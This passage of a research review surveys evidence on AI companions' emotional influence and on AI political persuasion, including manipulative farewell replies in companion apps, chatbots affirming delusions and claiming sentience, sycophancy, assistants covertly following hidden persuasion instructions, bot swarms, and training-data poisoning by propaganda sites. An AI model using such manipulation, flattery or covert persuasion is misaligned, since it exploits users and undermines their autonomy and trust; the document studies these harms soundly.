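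People disclose a lot to these systems. Participants in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort sharing personal information with an AI model at 68 out of 100 on average, and slightly higher when the model behaved more like a friend. Users can also come to rely on an agent's judgement of their feelings. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which classifies signs of emotional over-reliance in companion chats, describes users who let the AI decide whether they were overthinking a relationship or whether their reaction was justified.

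*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with people whose AI companions made their affection conditional. One woman's companion kept questioning whether she really loved him, however often she said yes. Participants described feeling pressured to reassure their companions and stay in the relationship. Their accounts describe what this pressure feels like but don't measure how common it is.

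None of this research follows the whole sequence through to a purchase. The closest evidence is Sabour and colleagues' trial, in which agents with a hidden objective steered people towards harmful ways of handling emotional problems.

### Comfort that serves the user and comfort that serves engagement

It's hard to tell from a transcript whether a comforting reply serves the user or the operator. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, separates replies that reinforce companionship from replies that maintain boundaries. A chatbot reinforces companionship if it flatters the user, makes itself seem more human, or presents itself as better than human company. It maintains boundaries if it reminds the user that it is an AI or encourages them to find support elsewhere. The distinction is useful for screening, but a warm reply may be what a grieving person needs, and an operator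 could easily add a suggestion to call a friend to a conversation designed to keep someone online.

A better test is to observe the assistant when the user's interests and the operator's diverge. If the comfort is meant to help the user, the assistant should stay just as warm when she says goodbye or turns down Fund A. Researchers can also follow people over time to check whether a design that makes them want more conversations leaves them better off.

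Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults, who talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity as it writes. The warm versions joked, described feelings, claimed personal experiences and expressed interest in building a relationship.

| Rating out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
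| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the conversation was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Compared only before and after the trial |

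The warm versions increased people's attachment, but participants did not find them more helpful, and a month of use made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. This is what one would expect from comfort that serves engagement. The effects were strongest at moderate warmth, and the most effusive version put people off.

The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than it looks. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people are often a little sad when something ends. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependence, meaning they liked the model less over time but wanted it more. About a quarter of people would have fitted this pattern if liking and wanting had risen and fallen at random. The difference between groups is more informative. The researchers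 estimate that one extra person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

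The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two people judged whether each app's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

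Next, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

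| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | n/a | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says the companion will suffer if left | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
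| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

Every tactic kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye did. The most effective was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" comes from this tactic, which raised the number of messages from almost none to between three and four. Part of this increase is normal in conversation, since most people will ask what the one more thing is. An app that did this at every goodbye could still take up a lot of its users' time.

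### Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how Jessie's reply had made them feel. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger was associated with more messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not with more time, which suggests that people stayed briefly to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement.

A second experiment with 1,160 people supports the finding on enjoyment. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. But the researchers varied the replies, not the emotions, so the evidence that the tactics work is stronger than the evidence for exactly why they work.

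Many people who kept talking were just being polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so courteously or otherwise softened their reply. Some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. This politeness gives a company more of the user's time.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary of this research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intent to manipulate them. That is encouraging, but the hint that arouses this curiosity is also the tactic people seem to mind least.

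### The costs to the company

Clumsy manipulation could lose a company customers. People who read that the companion would suffer without them, or that it was grabbing their arm, were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. They were also more inclined to hold the company legally liable. A demand for an answer made people more inclined to quit and to complain, but not to hold the company legally liable.

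The hint did not significantly worsen the results on any of these measures, although participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the hint look better. Participants were also imagining a single exchange, and someone who gets the same hint every night might tire of it. But if the result holds up, companies have little commercial reason to avoid the tactic that best keeps people online.

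De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companies wrote these tactics into their prompts, trained models to use them, or produced them by accident. Some may come from role-play, since users create many of the characters on these apps and may design a boyfriend to be possessive. All the apps except Flourish sold premium features, and several carried advertising, so their owners benefit from longer conversations whether or not they intended the tactics.

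### Reliance and distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments with goodbyes measure how many minutes people keep chatting, but attachment could also change what people believe and how they run their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. So that nobody had to read users' messages, Claude models rated each conversation for the risk that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. The study calls this risk "disempowerment potential".

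| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the top row would mean 76,000 of them. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

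In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or agreed that they were prophets. Other users asked Claude what to say to a partner at every step and sent its messages word for word. Some regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Because users usually asked for this validation or direction and Claude went along with it, most of these cases look more like sycophancy than an agent pursuing a hidden objective.

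In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average for conversations in which users had acted against their values. Thumbs-up ratings may therefore help a developer spot advice that users regret, but not delusions they still hold.

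The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. In a validation test, over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this counts a moderate case labelled severe as a success. Because the behaviour is so rare, even a low error rate matters a lot. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The method also misses cases, because an initial filter discarded around a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

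### Inside delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the extreme cases in much more detail. It used 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found many of them through a support group. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed their chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 because it flattered users.

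The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to suggest that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged them in only 17% of cases. The paper gives different figures in different places for how often the chatbots encouraged violence (17% and a third) and for the share of their messages that were sycophantic (more than 70% and more than 80%).

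A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time in a test sample. It was much less reliable on some labels, such as whether a chatbot had exaggerated its abilities. The researchers themselves checked every message flagged as suicidal or violent.

*DelusionEval* (2026) took conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and had current chatbots write the next reply. These newer models still showed behaviours characteristic of the spirals.

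### What chat logs cannot show about cause

When declarations of love, long conversations and delusion appear together in chat logs, it is hard to tell which caused which. A chatbot's declarations of love may draw people into longer conversations and then into delusion. But someone entering a manic episode might also write to a chatbot all night and declare their love for it, and a sycophantic model would reply in kind. The manic episode would then be the cause of the love, the long conversation and the delusion. Both explanations could also be true of the same person, with the illness starting the delusion and the chatbot making it worse.

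The logs also lack a comparison group. Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed, so they can't say how many others had similar conversations and were fine. They had no medical records for their participants either. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore's suitably cautious summary that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

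Anthropic's sample is far larger but has a similar problem, because it covers single conversations, with no information about the user's life before or afterwards. The study also found that, among conversations users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

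Only an experiment could settle the matter, and no ethics board would let researchers assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

### Trials that found relief, or no harm

De Freitas also led some of the best-known research on the benefits of AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. One of its studies followed about 1,100 people for a week, as the researchers explain in To Vima. The same kind of app can evidently comfort people and then make it hard for them to leave.

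Other trials have found neither benefit nor harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. It also didn't seem especially addictive. A follow-up four weeks later, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

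Findings on whether chatbots ease loneliness depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Some texted another student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot was no more effective than the journal. The evidence on older adults is too limited to support a conclusion. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found only three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total and very different results.

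These findings may be compatible if companions mainly provide short-term relief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to a lasting improvement in wellbeing. An hour of relief still helps a lonely person, as long as it doesn't replace time with other people.

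*Living with AI Companions* (2026) suggests that AI companions sometimes reduce users' contact with other people. Among Character.AI users surveyed twice, about a year apart, greater use of the app for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and some people may turn to companions because their social lives are already shrinking.

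The trials provide good evidence that using a companion for a few minutes a day over a few weeks does little harm to most adults. They can't rule out rare but serious harm. If a companion caused such harm to one user in a thousand, a trial with 183 people would probably include no cases.

### Who seems most at risk

Serious problems appear to be concentrated in a small group of intensive users. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, the rarer signs of emotional over-reliance came from a handful of conversations. Expressions of distress about separation, for example, appeared 27 times, but in only two transcripts.

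Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment among people who were in crisis, relied on Claude to function, were strongly attached to it, or treated it as an authority. Attachment and deference to authority were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm. These findings fit the accounts of delusional spirals. However, the same classifier scored both the user's vulnerability and the harm from the same conversation, so some of the link may come from how it scores dramatic conversations in general.

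People who want more social contact may also be more affected by AI companions. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, they tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who did reported a bigger effect on their relationships. The researchers measured the size of this effect regardless of whether it was good or bad, so a strong desire for company may make someone more open to help as well as harm.

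It is therefore reasonable to worry most about people who are isolated, in crisis or already prone to delusions, but nobody yet knows how much higher their risk is. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, likewise describes dependence as documented in some groups but not measured in the population as a whole.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on teenagers. De Freitas and colleagues say teenagers make up a large share of AI companion users and may be more susceptible to emotional influence, but the farewell experiments and the month-long trial tested only adults. Character.AI has already announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18.

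## From single conversations to public opinion

The savings assistant harms its users one at a time. Many people worry about something bigger, that AI agents could swing an election or change what a whole country believes. The argument has four premises:

1. AI agents can shift people's beliefs.
2. They talk to very large numbers of people.
3. Many of them answer to a few operators.
4. People can't easily see the influence.

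If all four premises hold, a few companies, or anyone who gains control of their models, could move public opinion without people noticing. But the evidence for the first two comes from different groups of people. To show that agents can persuade, researchers paid people to take part in persuasive conversations. The people in the huge audience mostly open an assistant for some other purpose.

### Voters in three countries

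The first premise has strong support, including from real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that the conversations lasted three rounds and the model had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its case to each person's political preferences.

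The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because nearly all already had a firm opinion of Trump.

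About a third of the initial shift remained when researchers recontacted participants weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. Conversations can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to a model for about seven minutes, and found sizable effects.

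In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to be truthful. An assistant could therefore mislead voters more when arguing for one side than for the other, even if its operator didn't intend it.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have put them on guard, but it also means they had agreed to the conversation.

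### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton, cites surveys that put the figure at 8% and 40% of adults, depending on the question. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 63% weren't comfortable using one to help choose a candidate. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a survey of registered voters in which 15% said they planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so.

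Few conversations with assistants are about politics. In a sample of American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, Anthropic found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day would still get 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation daily.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. A chatbot may have more influence in these races, because the voter knows less and has fewer ways to check the answer.

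The third premise is mostly true of assistants, since a few companies run the popular ones. The May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt showed how far one change can spread. The premise matters less for social media campaigns, where anyone can run an open-source model.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the whole argument under much more realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks to get used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

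For the next eight weeks, some participants used an assistant that followed a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others used an assistant without that instruction. At the end, some of this second group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in most other studies.

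| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| The same change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support at a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

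The hidden campaign had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Its effect on the scale was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in the vote was not distinguishable from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers chose this topic because it relates to jobs, money and AI, which people discuss more often than abortion or immigration. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

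But even people who received the hidden arguments didn't change their views much. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A sentence or two about basic income in a conversation about something else is probably too weak to persuade many people.

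The paper also describes a smaller, more worrying test. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to present social media favourably, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works much better when the user is already discussing the subject.

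### Whether users notice

Velez and colleagues found that users of the assistant with the hidden brief were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. The differences were 0.13 and 0.12 points on a five-point scale. These users were also a little less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it.

The researchers conclude that hidden persuasion could drive customers away, and that an operator who pushed harder would be easier to catch. That seems plausible for a blatant campaign, but participants with the biased assistant trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs, and sent it about as many messages. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary user would.

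Outsiders have a better chance, because they can compare many answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project did this with ChatGPT in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. It used the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races to ask each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two language models, which were not shown the memory setting, then rated every answer for partisan slant.

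With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. A user who saw only their own answer would have had almost no chance of noticing the slant. The results are preliminary, and the slant is very small.

If ChatGPT leans towards each user's own party, the slants roughly cancel out in the vote count, but they might still make each side surer of its views. Johnson noticed the same tendency and told NPR that ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser".

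### Chatbots and campaign bots in the 2026 midterms

In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. But the audit used single questions, and real users can press for an answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude for strategic voting options because she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat. The advice was meant to further her own goal, so it doesn't count as manipulation, though it could still have been bad. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots also got basic facts about voting wrong.

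Political campaigns have used AI agents to text voters. A person usually writes the first message, and the agent takes over if the voter replies. The firm Vector Political told NPR for *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Some people talked to its agent for hours. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the agents record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

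These agents work for a candidate, which is fine if the voter knows it. But some speak in the candidate's voice, and only some states require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. NPR names North Dakota and California, where the first message must say that the sender is a virtual assistant. Several of the firms told NPR that their clients preferred not to discuss the practice publicly.

None of this shows whether AI changed any midterm result. To find out, researchers would need to know who talked to an agent, what it said and how those people would otherwise have voted. Campaigns and AI companies hold most of the data on the first two, and the third requires a randomised experiment.

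### Crowds that aren't there

Someone without a popular assistant can instead have agents pose as members of the public. Social media bots like those in the survey by Zhang and colleagues can extend their reach through the network's own software and through real people. A network tends to show people posts that already have many likes and replies, so bots can get a post in front of real users by liking it and replying to it. If a bot convinces someone with 50,000 followers, that person can pass the message on to them.

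Bots that reply to one another make it look as if many people agree independently, and independent agreement can be strong evidence. Suppose ten people each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and you have no other information. If all ten reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If all ten are repeating one person, the odds are only 3 to 2. A reader who mistakes one person's ten bots for ten people will therefore be far too confident, even if that person is also right 60% of the time.

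Where the bots appear also matters. In a simple example, five of ten voters favor Yes and five favor No. Each voter's feed has room for four accounts, and at the start it shows two for Yes and two for No. Voters add their own view to those four and vote with the majority. Each voter therefore counts a three-to-two majority for their own side, and the vote is tied.

Now add two agents that always say Yes. Each pushes a No account out of any feed it enters.

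| Where the two agents appear | What happens | Yes–No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the feeds of two Yes voters | Both were voting Yes anyway | 5–5 |
| Both in the feed of one No voter | That voter switches, but one agent would have been enough | 6–4 |
| In the feeds of two different No voters | Each now counts three to two for Yes and switches | 7–3 |

If people look at their feeds again before voting, the change can spread. Any No voter who follows someone who has switched now sees three Yes accounts and switches too, though real people don't change their minds this easily.

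Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on 2,520 people in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*. The term "information gerrymandering" comes from electoral gerrymandering, in which a party draws district boundaries so that its opponents waste votes. In a network, a party wastes influence when its members mostly talk to people who already agree with them. It does best by reaching as many opponents as possible with just enough influence to change their votes.

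Their games had two parties of 12 players. Each player could see how some of the others intended to vote and had four minutes to change their own vote. Players had a reason to compromise, because they earned the most if their party won more than 60% of the vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did.

When everyone saw equal numbers from each party, neither party had an advantage. The researchers then rearranged who could see whom, while keeping every player's number of viewers the same. The party favoured by the new arrangement won 57% of the vote on average and as much as 67%. In another version, six well-placed bots that never changed their vote gave their party an average of 53% of the vote. That party also won more games, but not by enough to rule out chance.

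When both parties had bots, neither gained any votes, but every game ended in deadlock. Rival manipulators can therefore do damage even when their effects on the vote cancel out, by leaving people unable to agree.

The players had no real political loyalties and knew nothing about each other except how they intended to vote. But Stewart and colleagues found similarly lopsided networks in online political discussions and in several legislatures, so the conditions exist outside the laboratory. This doesn't show that they decided any votes.

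### AI swarms

Older bots were fairly easy to catch because they posted similar text at similar times. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI agents that avoid this pattern. These agents keep consistent identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in different styles, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. They could work out which communities to join, test many versions of a message, and stay in a community for years.

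Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional and cite some evidence against their own case. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the people who ran the campaign were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. AI does make posts cheaper, but the Russian campaign's problem was partly that few people saw its posts, and writing more of them doesn't guarantee a larger audience.

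Developers have caught real operations that resemble simple swarms. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media. Claude wrote some of the posts and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Two months later OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that generated posts and then replies to them. OpenAI saw little sign that AI had helped such operations reach more people. Developers only see campaigns that use their own models, so these reports can't show how common swarms are.

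Schroeder and colleagues also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits, apparently so that AI developers' software will collect them as training data. If this works, an AI assistant could repeat the propaganda to people who trust it, without the assistant's operator knowing.

### The experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a field test of such agents took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, University of Zurich researchers experimented on the forum's members without their knowledge, using accounts that posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. The experiment became a scandal after the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025.

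Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed personal details such as the poster's age, gender and politics from their posting history. Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

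The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and that people had come there to talk to other people. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

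The forum's members had gone there to have their views challenged, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's view moved or how long the change lasted. Because the paper was never formally published, other researchers haven't been able to examine the comparison with human commenters properly. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed. Its accounts posted for months in a forum full of practised arguers, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

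### The price of a vote

An agent can persuade only people who talk to it, and getting them to do so costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaign videos. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

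The researchers then tried to recruit people outside the experiments. They ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, some offering a $1 payment, and worked out what a conversation would cost on Prolific, a paid survey website.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per extra vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
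| Meta advert for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advert with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot conversation on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper but are hard to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid Meta advert had even a short conversation, and the response to Vector Political's texts was similar.

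Chatbots appear cheaper than videos almost entirely because Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep their full experimental effect in the real world, while videos would keep only 1%. That was the lowest estimate for videos from the 12 experts they asked; the median was 14%. With the median, each vote won through YouTube would cost about $7, a small fraction of the chatbot price. If chatbots also kept only 1% of their effect, each vote they won would cost at least $4,800. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two differently, and conclude that chatbots don't yet pose a much greater threat than existing methods.

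The cost per vote is lower for a company that already runs a popular assistant, because it doesn't have to recruit anyone. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation to run the model. If a conversation had a lasting effect of five points, that would come to $1 per vote.

### The case against panic

In *Generative AI and elections*, which condenses the argument of their essay "Don't Panic (Yet)", Simon and Altay call current fears "overblown in light of the available evidence". They and other sceptics make several points that the experiments largely support.

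People have limited attention, and many avoid politics when they can. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". In experiments, researchers pay participants to read what the model writes. Even when persuasion works, most of the effect fades within months. And if AI helps both campaigns in an election equally, their efforts should roughly cancel out.

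Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive models. If these worked as well outside the laboratory, someone should have seen the results by now. The lack of visible results is decent evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because even a well-designed study would struggle to detect a one-point shift in an election. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch also doubts that the laboratory results carry over, but warns that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

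The point about attention is strong for campaigns that have to find an audience, but much weaker for assistants, whose users come to them. Johnson chose to give ChatGPT hours of attention, which no political advert could get. Few people do this so far, but the number could grow, and the social media test by Velez and colleagues suggests that a hidden slant works better on someone who has raised the subject.

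It matters less that persuasion fades if people ask for advice just before they vote. Johnson used ChatGPT to go through his ballot, which suggests some people will.

One operator's bias also doesn't cancel out by itself. Two campaigns can run opposing adverts, but a user who consults a single assistant hears only from that assistant's operator. To offset the bias, other assistants would have to lean the other way about as strongly and reach about as many people. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, since honest groups won't impersonate people and social networks tend to reward outrage more than careful argument.

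### Multiplying reach by effect

A rough calculation shows how much the dispute depends on the gap between experiments and ordinary life. Suppose 50 million voters use one assistant and its operator secretly favours a candidate. The number of extra votes is

votes = users × share who ask about the election × lasting effect in experiments × share of that effect that survives in ordinary use.

The estimate uses the two survey figures, 8% and 40%, for the share who ask. For the lasting effect, it uses the five points that Chen and colleagues found after a month. For the share that survives, it uses the lowest, median and highest answers from their experts (1%, 14% and 60%) and the 100% they assumed for chatbots.

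| Share of the effect that survives | If 8% of users ask | If 40% of users ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
| 14% | 28,000 votes | 140,000 votes |
| 60% | 120,000 votes | 600,000 votes |
| 100% | 200,000 votes | 1,000,000 votes |

The result is five times larger with the higher survey figure than with the lower one, and 60 times larger with the most optimistic expert's estimate than with the most pessimistic expert's. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the laboratory effect survives. The experts were also guessing about video adverts, not chatbots.

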